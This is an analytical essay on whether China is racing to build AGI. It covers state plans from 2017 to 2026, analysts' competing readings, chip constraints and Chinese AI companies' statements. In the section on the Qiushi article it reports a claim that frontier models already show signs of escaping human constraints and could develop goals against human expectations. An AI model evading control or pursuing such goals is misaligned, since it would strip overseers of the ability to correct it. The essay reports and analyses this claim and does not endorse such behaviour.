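**A province subsidises "AGI" start-ups.** In 2023 Anhui's government co-hosted a national "general AI" contest that drew more than 300 teams. According to the Jamestown article, winners could get large provincial subsidies if their projects settled in Anhui. That condition suggests the province wanted companies, jobs and tax revenue, since a government that mainly wanted AGI soon would care less about where the work happened.

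The city of Beijing is harder to judge. In its 2023 plans, it called the need for compute "urgent", promised priority access for teams building large models and sought more compute from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. But the compute was for many competing teams, and the city also wanted independent safety tests and security assessments. This looks more like an effort to catch up quickly than a race to AGI.

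CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems in Wuhan helps China towards general AI. If that is right, wide use is a way of reaching AGI, and a city could be racing without moving any money away from diffusion. The definition's funding test would miss this, though the other four tests would still apply.

**A founder says AGI is the goal while the state asks for factory software.** The company may be racing even though the state is not, depending on what the company does when the two aims compete for the same chips and engineers. The founder's words are weak evidence. Zhu complains that most company people who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds, and Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* notes that even people within one company often lack a shared definition. It would be much stronger evidence if the company kept its best researchers on frontier training and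 turned down profitable factory contracts. If the state then excused the company from the factory work, the state would be moving towards a race too.

**The state limits AI researchers' travel.** This is the hardest case because it comes close to meeting the secrecy test. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing a later Bloomberg report. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that new rules also let officials stop citizens from leaving if they are judged a danger to "industrial or technological security".

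Beijing has long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, so it evidently now considers AI researchers strategic assets. For the sake of control, it is accepting the risk that Chinese companies may find it harder to recruit and keep talented people, which could slow the research. A government that only wanted to avoid dependence on the US would have the same reason to prevent leaks as one racing to AGI.

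A state that wanted to keep AGI secret would be unlikely to let its labs publish their best work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that lab leaders felt no government pressure to close their models. It also noted reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. If Beijing imposed those restrictions and stopped researchers from publishing, it would meet the secrecy test.

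### The same tests for the United States

The US government doesn't clearly meet any of the five tests either. It has set no target date for AGI. Companies own the chips, the labs compete with each other, and the government hasn't cut spending on the use of AI to pay for frontier training. American labs keep their strongest models closed, but mostly by their own choice.

Some US companies come much closer to racing. Sam Altman has written that OpenAI is beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, and the Stargate data-centre project was meant to spend $100 billion a year, compared with the Bank of China's $28 billion a year for the whole AI industry. Spending this much before the revenue exists is the kind of sacrifice the definition requires. A fair comparison is between these companies and Chinese companies, and between the US government and the Politburo.

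Export controls are the best evidence that the US government cares about who gets to AGI first. Chan writes that fear of China reaching AGI first became a key rationale for the controls, which cost American chipmakers sales. Strictly speaking, the controls aren't racing, because slowing a rival down doesn't bring America's own AGI closer, but that distinction might not reassure Chinese officials.

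## What Chinese state plans say about AGI

A mention of AGI in a Chinese document can mean very little, so it is more useful to check what the document requires officials to do, by when and with whose money. The eight most relevant documents date from 2017 to 2026 and range from a State Council plan addressed to every province to a Party journal article that contains no orders.

### The 2017 plan

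The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July. In a cover note to the Chinese original, the Council told every province, ministry and agency to carry out the plan. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017), lists it as valid national government policy. The plan isn't a law and carries no penalties.

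The State Council set three deadlines:

- **2020:** keep pace with the world's most advanced countries, with a core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan.
- **2025:** make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry worth over 400 billion yuan.
- **2030:** lead the world overall in AI theory, technology and applications, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan.

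The plan uses the term for AGI once, in a box of research topics. The last of five topics under "big data intelligence theory" is data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI. The standard English version, by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, renders this as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", so a search for AGI in the English text finds nothing. The same translation may make the plan sound more competitive than it is. It says China will become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, but the Chinese word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would allow for several such centres.

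Some passages come closer to AGI without using the term. The State Council wanted "hybrid" intelligence whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level, though "hybrid" here means people and machines working together. It also asked for AI that generalises well, brain-inspired systems with common sense, and an early start on basic research that might change the direction of the field. A scientist who wanted to build AGI could have applied for funding under any of these headings. So CSET had some basis for dating China's intent to build AGI to this plan, but the State Council didn't ask anyone to build a human-level machine by any date.

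One aim in the plan's opening paragraph is to build China's "first-mover advantage" in AI. This aim is probably the source of the mandate that CSET found Chinese scholars working under, and it covers AI as a whole.

The State Council gave no budget. It wanted public money to guide investment and the market to supply most of it, and it left the choice of technical approach largely to companies. It did invoke the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", and it set up a major national science project for AI, but AGI isn't among the theories and technologies it listed for that project. It also told publicly funded researchers to share their results, which a government wouldn't do if it wanted to keep a breakthrough to itself.

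An office in the science ministry was to push the plan forward, with annual and mid-term reviews, while other ministries filled in the details. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives one example in English, a three-year action plan from the industry ministry with some concrete measures of progress for 2020. The State Council had therefore built a system for holding officials to targets, none of which was AGI.

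### Two Politburo meetings, 2018 and 2023

On 31 October 2018, the Politburo held one of its occasional expert lectures, on AI. According to the state media summary, Xi said afterwards that AI was a strategic technology and that developing it faster was an important way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted scientists to venture into the "no man's land" of research and the rest of the economy to use what they found.

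The published summary doesn't mention AGI or contain a new target or budget. Such summaries signal priorities but don't order anyone to act. This one mattered because Xi had put his own authority behind a goal the State Council had set the year before.

The Politburo brought up AGI itself on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, at its regular spring review of the economy. According to the official summary's only sentence on the subject, China should "attach importance to" developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence), create a good environment for innovation and guard against the risks. The sentence before it is about electric cars, charging points and energy storage, so the Politburo was treating general AI as one promising industry among several.

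"Attach importance to" is also a mild instruction. Officials learn from it that the subject is in favour, but not what to deliver. When the Politburo reviewed the economy again that July, the summary called for the "safe development of artificial intelligence" and left out the word "general". Party drafters carefully repeat fixed phrases when a goal is settled, so the omission suggests that AGI had not become a settled goal.

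### Beijing's municipal measures

The Politburo's April sentence was short and mild, but the city of Beijing published draft measures on general AI about two weeks later and a final version at the end of May 2023. The measures borrowed the Politburo's language about innovation and risk.

The final version has 21 measures. Besides the help with compute, the city promised better training data, open tests for large models, and trials of the technology in medicine, finance, transport, scientific research and government services. One heading refers to "large models and other general AI technology", using "general AI" in the modest sense.

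Another, more ambitious measure supports "new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired systems, robots that learn by acting in the world, and general-purpose agents driven by "value and causality". This closely resembles the research programme of Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a state-backed institute in Beijing and clearly uses "general AI" to mean something like human-level AI. Beijing's city government had therefore committed in writing to supporting research on AGI in that sense, which went further than any national document that year.

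The measures guide the city's departments and districts and have no force over other provinces or national ministries. They set no date for AGI. A companion plan for 2023–25 set a dated target, but it was for the city's core AI industry to reach 300 billion yuan by 2025.

### The April 2025 study session

The Politburo held another study session on AI on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's releases. At this session, Xi spoke of seizing the opportunity and winning the advantage. He said this would take breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, so he meant more than putting existing AI to use. He also admitted that China still had weaknesses in theory and core technology.

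Xi invoked the "new whole-nation system", the Party's name for pooling the efforts of government, companies and universities behind a strategic technology. China's leaders would probably use this phrase if they ever announced a Manhattan Project for AGI. But Xi asked people to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, which China needs for all its computing, including AGI.

State media summed up his message as self-reliance, a focus on applications, and healthy and orderly development. The summary doesn't contain the term for AGI and, like the 2018 summary, has no deadline or budget.

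### "AI Plus"

The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions, issued in August 2025, set the firmest numerical targets of any of these documents. They call for more than 70% of the country to have adopted new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The policy covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and international cooperation.

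These targets are less precise than they look, because the State Council didn't explain how to measure uptake. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as a new smart device, China could get most of the way to 90% through ordinary phone sales. It could certainly reach the target without any model stronger than those of 2025.

The policy covers frontier research in its section on supporting conditions. The State Council called for more work on basic theory, support for several technical approaches at once, new model architectures, and more efficient ways to train and run models. It didn't mention AGI and gave no date or funding amount for any of this work.

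The policy has the usual force of State Council opinions, and the NDRC coordinates the work. In practice, the half of the policy with the 70% target probably carries more weight than the half about "supporting several technical approaches". Provincial officials can report progress towards 70%, and their superiors can compare them with officials in neighbouring provinces. Progress on supporting several approaches is much harder to report.

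### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The Party's Central Committee set out its priorities for 2026–30 in the Proposal of October 2025. It demanded "extraordinary measures", again through the whole-nation system, to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, advanced machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

AI is not on that list. The Proposal covers it separately, calling for breakthroughs in theory and core technology and for full implementation of AI Plus, so that China can take the "commanding heights" of AI *applications*. The Central Committee is evidently willing to call for a crash programme in public, since it did so for chips and machine tools.

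The Proposal doesn't mention AGI, but the full plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, mentions it in the half-sentence about exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Someone chose to add the term to the country's main planning document, and a laboratory that wants public money for AGI can now cite it.

As an instruction, though, the phrase is about as weak as Chinese planning language gets. "Explore" is one of the words that Ang used to identify vague, or "grey", directives. The half-sentence includes no target year, budget or definition of success. Later plans from the science or industry ministries could add all three, which would matter much more than the appearance of the phrase itself.

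### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's journal of theory and policy, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. The article is signed Qing Yuan, with no title or institution given. Most of it is a conventional statement of China's position on international AI rules, but one sentence is unusual.

Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan added, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and risks that "threaten human survival" could even arise. The term usually means a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability.

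Some Chinese readers take the original term, *zhineng baofa*, as a looser "intelligence burst", which might mean only that AI is advancing quickly, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The rest of Qing Yuan's article favours the stronger meaning, since Qing Yuan describes AI as able to improve itself and writes that advanced agents already show signs of "continuous self-evolution". The warning about human survival is the same in either translation.

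Chinese officials had expressed concern about AI risk before. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list compiled by an American institute that warns about superintelligence, goes back to the 2017 plan. But in 2017 the State Council worried about jobs in the short term and social ethics in the long term, and referred only briefly to robots becoming "alienated" from people. The Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, had already covered superintelligence in January 2026, in a dialogue with the AI scientist Zeng Yi. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers the *Qiushi* sentence the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

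The leadership may have intended the sentence about human extinction as a signal. *Qiushi* represents the Central Committee's views more directly than almost any other publication, and its editors are unlikely to have let such a sentence through by accident. The timing also fits, since Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Xi's appeal for countries to work together on the risks. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's account of the meeting gave few details.

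On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter piece drawn from the first part of the article. It repeated the warning in full but left out the proposed remedies. The decision to republish the warning suggests that no one senior had objected to it.

The other reading is that the warning was the view of the journal or its author, and that policy hadn't changed. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference several times but doesn't attribute the warning to him. Xinhua's commentary on the speech contains no similar warning, though Qing Yuan repeats the commentary's passage on building laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. The extinction warning therefore seems to be an addition to Xi's published line. Only two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to the Straits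 Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

Qing Yuan's remedies also seem far too mild for the danger. The article calls for "red lines" and for AI to stay under human control at all times, but it also wants industry to have reasonable room to experiment, and it never suggests slowing AI development. It proposes that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Starting there is sensible diplomacy, but it is a strange response to a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan blames poor cooperation partly on "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, plainly meaning the United States.

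Senior people had most likely decided that a Party journal could describe the danger in these terms, and perhaps that doing so would be useful before a summit. The reprint makes it unlikely that the sentence was one writer's private opinion, but the remedies are so mild that the leadership had probably not adopted a new policy.

Either way, the article doesn't commit the state to anything. It doesn't use the term for AGI, although it discusses something more extreme. It also doesn't show how China would respond if its leaders came to believe in an intelligence explosion. They might want to reach one before the Americans or want nobody to reach one, and Qing Yuan doesn't argue for either.

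### What the documents commit the state to

| Document | Frontier research | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Lead the world in theory and technology by 2030; AGI is one research topic | Core AI industry of over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| Politburo study session, 2018 | General support for original research | General support for use in the economy |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | "Attach importance to" general AI | Nothing specific |
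| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Help with compute and data; support for "new paths" to general AI | Trials in medicine, finance, transport and public services |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Breakthroughs in theory; concentrated effort on chips and basic software | A focus on applications |
| AI Plus opinions, 2025 | Support for theory and new model architectures, without a target | Over 70% uptake by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 |
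| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | "Explore" paths to general AI, without a date | Full implementation of AI Plus |
| *Qiushi* article, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

Every figure for money or uptake is in the right-hand column, partly because diffusion is easier to count. A planner can set a target for the number of firms that use AI, but would struggle to set one for theoretical breakthroughs. Still, a government racing to AGI could have set targets for what frontier research needs, such as the size of the largest training cluster or spending on training runs, and these documents contain none. Analysts disagree about how much that omission reveals about Beijing's priorities.

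### What public documents can't show

People outside the Chinese government can see only what officials choose to publish. The State Council's notice of the 2017 plan is marked "for public release," but officials also write many documents that they don't release. The published record of a Politburo meeting is a summary of a few paragraphs. The summaries of the 2018 and 2025 study sessions leave out the experts' lectures and the discussion that followed, so if a Politburo member asked in April 2025 how soon China could have AGI, the summary would not include the question or the answer.

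The absence of an AGI programme from the five-year plan doesn't prove that there isn't one, because China has left projects unnamed in a public plan before. Its science and technology plan for 2006–20 announced 16 "megaprojects" but named only 13, and analysts generally assume that the other three were military.

State plans can omit informal instructions as well as classified programmes. Leaders write instructions in the margins of reports, and regulators telephone companies or call their executives in for a meeting. For example, the outside world learned of the travel limits on AI researchers through Bloomberg's reporting in May 2026. Beijing could use the same methods to tell a company to use its best chips for training, or to delay a release, without this appearing in any plan. The lack of a budget in these documents is also weak evidence, because Chinese plans often leave funding to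 later decisions by ministries, provinces and state banks.

But China's leaders can hide only so much in public plans, because they use them to tell large numbers of officials, bankers and company managers what to do. They couldn't mobilise the whole country behind AGI without telling these people, so the absence of AGI targets is good evidence that no open national drive for AGI was under way by early December 2026. It is much weaker evidence against a small secret programme, which might need only a few hundred researchers, one well-guarded data centre and a handful of officials who know its purpose.

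## Applications first or AGI first: how analysts read Beijing

Analysts largely agree about what these plans contain but disagree about the aims behind them. Some think China's leaders mainly want to spread AI through the economy and have little interest in AGI, while others think they want AGI as well.

The best-known advocate of the applications-first view is Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve other industries and services. In June, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Being AGI-pilled means believing that AGI is coming soon and will change everything.

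Matthew Johnson, who wrote the Jamestown Foundation article, thinks Beijing is pursuing AGI as well as widespread use of AI. Hannas and Chang at CSET think so too, and told Kuo that China and the West are talking about "the same endgame".

### The case for applications first

Chan starts from the plans, which set firm targets for adoption but none for AGI. He thinks AI+ closely resembles "Internet+", an initiative Beijing launched in 2015 to spread the internet through industry and public services. Nobody "won" the internet, he argues, and what mattered in the long run was who made the most of it. If Chinese officials think of AI in the same way, a few months' lead in models isn't worth much to them.

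They may also doubt that AGI is close. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Chan finds that American and Chinese technologists also differ on timing. In February 2026 Microsoft's AI chief predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A senior DeepSeek researcher spoke of 10 to 20 years in a 2025 warning about jobs, which Chan calls rare for China.

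Chinese enthusiasm for AGI has also risen and then fallen. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025) quotes a ChinaTalk report that some delegates to the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but that a year later most considered AGI distant and detached from China's economic reality.

China has a strong economic motive to use AI widely. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke link this to the leadership's attempt to move the economy away from low-cost exports. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, adds that China's low birth rate will shrink its workforce, which makes robots attractive. Officials have to deal with these problems whether or not AGI arrives.

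Chan also points to spending, telling Congress that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about twelve times what Alibaba had planned to spend over three years. This gap is better evidence of what Chinese companies can afford than of what the government wants. A government that cared enough could make up some of the difference, as Beijing is doing for semiconductors. Chan calls that programme "Manhattan Project-like", and the comparison with it is his best argument, because it shows what a Chinese crash programme looks like and nobody has found a similar one for AGI.

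In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026), Chan describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical things such as cars and robots. He thinks they do this partly because chip scarcity keeps them from matching American compute and partly because the government steers them towards it.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, made a broader version of the argument in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. He rejects the idea of a contest with a single finish line and says that the United States and China are not converging on the same path. He and Jim Mitre had already argued, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, that there are at least five AI races, including races to use AI in the economy and in national security. Most of this concerns whether finishing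 first would bring dominance. Beijing could believe in a single finish line even if Kahl is right that there isn't one.

Rinehart reports that at a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead in AI hasn't destabilised relations with China more. If Xi Jinping took seriously what the American labs say about AI transforming the economy, he ought to find that lead almost intolerable. The panel largely left the question unanswered. The obvious answer is that Xi doesn't believe the labs, but he could also believe them and have concluded that China needs its own chips before it can do anything about the lead.

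### How much of the race is American

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that a race to AGI is under way among US companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". The companies tell Washington that America will lose to China unless it builds more power stations, drops state regulation and lets them train on copyrighted work.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the same message through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay opposing safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

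David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, partly agrees. On the Brookings podcast he said that talk of a race in the US largely rationalises policies that have other motives. But he thought the race was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he saw a political and economic imperative behind it.

American companies clearly benefit from the story that China is racing to AGI, which is a good reason to discount what they say about China. But their benefit isn't evidence about what Beijing wants, since a claim can serve their interests and still be true. Johnson and the CSET researchers work from Chinese documents, not from what OpenAI tells Congress.

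Chinese sources call for the same caution. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation*, published by the state-owned China Daily in September 2026, reported that China was moving away from focusing only on technological development. That message would suit a government that wanted to reassure foreigners. It also fits badly with Chan's account, in which application was the main aim all along.

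### The case for AGI as well

In Johnson's account, wide use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China control of a technology that others might withhold. Besides the national plans, he cites a centre for AGI software that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened in 2024. He also cites an April 2025 Shanghai notice that divided AGI into five subfields: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

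His conclusions often go beyond the documents he cites. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and that the AI+ opinions "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", although the State Council's targets were for the uptake of devices and agents. If a document counts as evidence of AGI ambitions whether or not it mentions AGI, no document could count as evidence against those ambitions.

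Chan, by contrast, usually takes mentions of AGI in Chinese policy documents to mean general-purpose AI, so few documents could count against his view either.

In a May 2025 study of Wuhan, CSET describes two projects in the same high-tech zone. The first, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced in 2021, is a "general AI platform" to bring AI into local industry, science and commerce. It runs on a computing centre that was reportedly serving 300 companies by September 2024. The centre also hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data.

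The second project is a "large-scale social simulator" from an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in 2022, with Song-Chun Zhu as its chief scientist. The simulator is a virtual society in which millions of simulated people interact, so that officials can test how a policy might play out. Zhu has said it will help manage big cities, for example by monitoring how people move around.

CSET considers this a different route to AGI from the American one. The developers give an AI values that motivate it to explore, and CSET expects those values to be the Party's. The AI then learns by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one, whereas most large models learn from a fixed body of text and images. The developers hope that running more of the city will make the AI more general, which will in turn make it better at running the city.

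The study shows that well-connected scientists want to reach AGI this way and that state bodies support their work. It is less convincing about the government's aims. CSET calls AGI a "national goal" from the start, and much of its account of the plan to extend the project across China comes from the developers' own statements. One institute promises on its website to be "based in Wuhan" and to serve the whole country, but a local institute seeking national funding would say the same. A government with no interest in AGI could also pay for a simulator that tracks crowds and predicts public opinion.

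Wuhan doesn't look like an American-style frontier effort either. Its computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in 2024. If that figure is for the usual 16-bit arithmetic, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match it. CSET would reply that a centre this small fits Zhu's approach, which is supposed to need only "small data" for "big tasks".

The two sides often explain the same facts in different ways:

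| Evidence | Applications first | AGI as well |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ targets for adoption | They show what Beijing cares about | They are half of the strategy, and wide use also gives AI more to learn from |
| Support for robots, a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund | Robots help factories and make up for a shrinking workforce | Embodied AI is a route to AGI |
| Local "AGI" schemes | "AGI" means little more than "AI" | Cities are trying out a national policy |
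| The chip programme | This is Beijing's real crash programme | China wants to control every layer of technology that AGI needs |

### Does a focus on wide use rule out a frontier push?

In robotics, pursuing applications and pursuing AGI may be hard to separate. On the Brookings podcast, Chan described a "data flywheel" in which factories install robots, the robots collect data, and companies use the data to build better robots. He expects China to innovate faster than the US in robotics. CSET adds that an AI learning this way could become generally intelligent.

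Several senior Chinese scientists believe this. CSET named some of them in its reply to op-eds in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, praised China for concentrating on applications. CSET answered that China had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these scientists also doubt that language models alone will be enough. Whether robots and simulators will do any better is an open question.

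Chinese labs can also present frontier research as adoption. Qian describes a system at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, that fed records of its own work back into training and produced over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this as a contribution to the state's AI+ targets, whereas an American lab might have called it a step towards AI that improves itself. Qian doesn't think the institute was hiding anything, since Chinese researchers have little reason to use Silicon Valley's vocabulary.

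But wide use and frontier training compete for chips, so Johnson's claim that the two goals reinforce each other describes policy documents better than it describes how data centres use their chips. While chips are scarce, someone has to decide which use comes first, and the government's targets favour adoption.

### Do local AGI schemes show national intent?

CSET points out that national technology programmes in China usually begin as local demonstrations, and that Wuhan has hosted at least two of these before. This is weak evidence that Wuhan's current effort will become national policy, because Chinese cities also run many pilots that go no further. To judge its chances, we would need to know how often local demonstrations become national policy, and CSET gives no figure.

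Many local schemes seem to use the term "general AI" because it is fashionable. In December 2023, eight months after the Politburo mentioned general AI, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest that drew more than 120 companies. The host city, Ulanqab, is trying to attract data centres, so local officials had good reason to borrow the Politburo's phrase even if they had no particular interest in AGI.

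The Beijing institute and the first Wuhan project are harder to dismiss, because both began before the Politburo used the phrase and both had support from national bodies. The science and education ministries backed the Beijing institute. CSET also cites the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, whose 2025 guide to AGI projects covers simulated societies and AI that learns through a body. All this is better evidence of national interest than any contest in Anhui or Inner Mongolia, but it shows only that the state funds AGI research, which it could do for decades without hurrying.

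Beijing also gave AI adoption more weight than AGI when it took parts of the local schemes national. The AI+ policy sets targets and deadlines for adoption, while the five-year plan covers AGI in half a sentence.

### Choice or shortage

If China is holding back only because it lacks chips, its restraint could end once it has them. Qian thinks the chip shortage has shaped even how Chinese scientists imagine AGI. Researchers who can't get enough compute have an incentive to favour theories in which compute matters less, and embodied AI suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

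The dates suggest that chip scarcity only partly explains China's approach to AI. The broad American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, but CSET traces Chinese interest in brain-inspired AI to 2014, Zhu's institute opened in 2020, and Beijing scientists proposed embodiment as a path to AGI in 2021. The shortage may have made these ideas more popular, but it didn't create them. The policy of spreading new technology through the economy is also older than the controls, since Internet+ dates from 2015.

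Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington had relaxed its own controls on them. This comes close to a test of whether a lack of chips is all that keeps China from racing to AGI, because a government held back only by that shortage would have bought them. But Chinese leaders knew that Washington could cut off the supply again, so they may have wanted more compute but not trusted this source.

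China's companies are in a different position from its government. Chan expects them to lag on compute for the foreseeable future. Money is also a constraint. Edelman thinks Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon together probably generate more spare cash than the Party could currently put into AI. With more chips and money, companies like DeepSeek would almost certainly train bigger models.

The chip shortage therefore explains the companies' restraint better than the government's. Plentiful chips would probably speed up Chinese frontier research without starting a national race, because China's leaders would still have to deal with an ageing workforce and modernise the economy. But they would have one less reason to be patient. Chinese chipmakers are expanding quickly, with Huawei and Cambricon alone expected to supply about 1.25 million AI chips in 2026, so it could become clear within a few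 years whether a larger supply changes Beijing's approach.

### Where they agree, and what would change their minds

Both sides accept that AI is a top priority for Xi, that Beijing is serious about spreading its use, and that some Chinese companies want AGI. Both also think the US gives too little attention to putting AI to use. Neither side describes a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Johnson says that Beijing's pursuit of AGI is not a "quixotic moonshot", and CSET stresses that China is following several paths at once. CSET does write that the two countries are in a race to build AGI, but its evidence shows only that the Chinese state supports AGI research, not that it gives up other goals to get there first.

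Chan has said most clearly what would make him reconsider: a rush to import chips, Beijing taking over companies' computing power, or a shift from open to closed models. The shift to closed models looks the most likely, given reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models. But it would be ambiguous evidence, because a government might also close its models for commercial reasons or to stop other countries from misusing them.

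Johnson and CSET haven't set out similar tests, but both made predictions that can be checked. In October 2025 Johnson expected the strategy to bring more prescriptive targets "in the short run", including targets for what models can do. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 set no such target for AGI. Ministries could still add some, but if their plans contain only adoption targets, Johnson should be less confident.

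CSET expects Beijing to extend the Wuhan project to other cities if it succeeds. If other cities adopted the simulator only to manage traffic and crowds, that would support Chan's reading, whereas state funding to run it on far more compute, with AGI as the stated aim, would support CSET's.

### Did 2026 move anyone?

The five-year plan makes it hard to read *tongyong rengong zhineng* as meaning only versatile chatbots, which is how Chan had read it in earlier documents. Qian points out that the plan mentions paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in one sentence and "general-purpose large models" in the next, as separate things. Qian concludes that the reassuring view of China is becoming "harder to sustain" and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

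She also notes that Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session on AI, thinks an AGI would have to notice what is happening around it, act, and adjust to objects and people, as well as process data. So the leaders had at least heard from someone who takes AGI seriously.

Chan's conclusion from February did not change after the plan came out. He repeated it in testimony in April and on a podcast in June. This is reasonable, because the plan weakened his translation of the term much more than his claim about priorities. Beijing could be pursuing AGI and still rank it well below factories, hospitals and chips.

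Opinion outside the two camps moved further. In September, *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) already described the claim that China isn't AGI-pilled as one that experts had insisted on "for a long time". Two months later, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies were becoming AGI-pilled, though not yet convinced about superintelligence. Both sources were at least partly about companies, where views can change without a change in the Politburo's position.

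Chan's *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the dangers of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s, and now go well beyond what energy security would require. Chan offers this as a model for how Beijing might come to care about AI safety, but its view of AGI could change in the same way. If it did, Chan's reading of Beijing in June 2026 could have been correct and still be a poor guide to what Beijing does in 2028.

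## What Chinese AI companies say and do about AGI

The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want AGI, in far plainer terms than those used in any state plan. Chan wrote in a March 2026 Brookings article on China's AI races that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than American developers do, and named Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions. More Chinese developers have talked about AGI since then.

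### DeepSeek

Liang gave his first interview in May 2023, the month his investment firm, High-Flyer, named its new AI company DeepSeek. "We're going to do AGI," he told the Chinese business outlet Waves, in the translation of *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). He admitted he probably couldn't give a commercial reason for it, because basic research pays badly. The venture capitalists he had approached wanted products and a quick exit.

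In July 2024 he told Waves that "our destination is AGI" and that it might take two, five or ten years. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says the company's problem is the ban on shipments of advanced chips and has never been money. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training, and another to less efficient use of data.

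High-Flyer's purchases are better evidence than Liang's words. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, the firm was putting 1 billion yuan into a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang said a few chips would have been enough for trading.

The latest account of Liang's views is an apparent record of his four-hour meeting with DeepSeek's investors, leaked in late July 2026. They had invested in the company's first funding round open to outsiders, which was completed in May and worth 50 billion yuan (about $7.3 billion). Liang hasn't confirmed the record, but he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the record is largely genuine.

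In the version translated in Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek builds each model mainly to help its own researchers build the next one, with other users second, and that this is the fastest route to AGI. He says the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning as it works, and that nobody in the world has found a method that really works.

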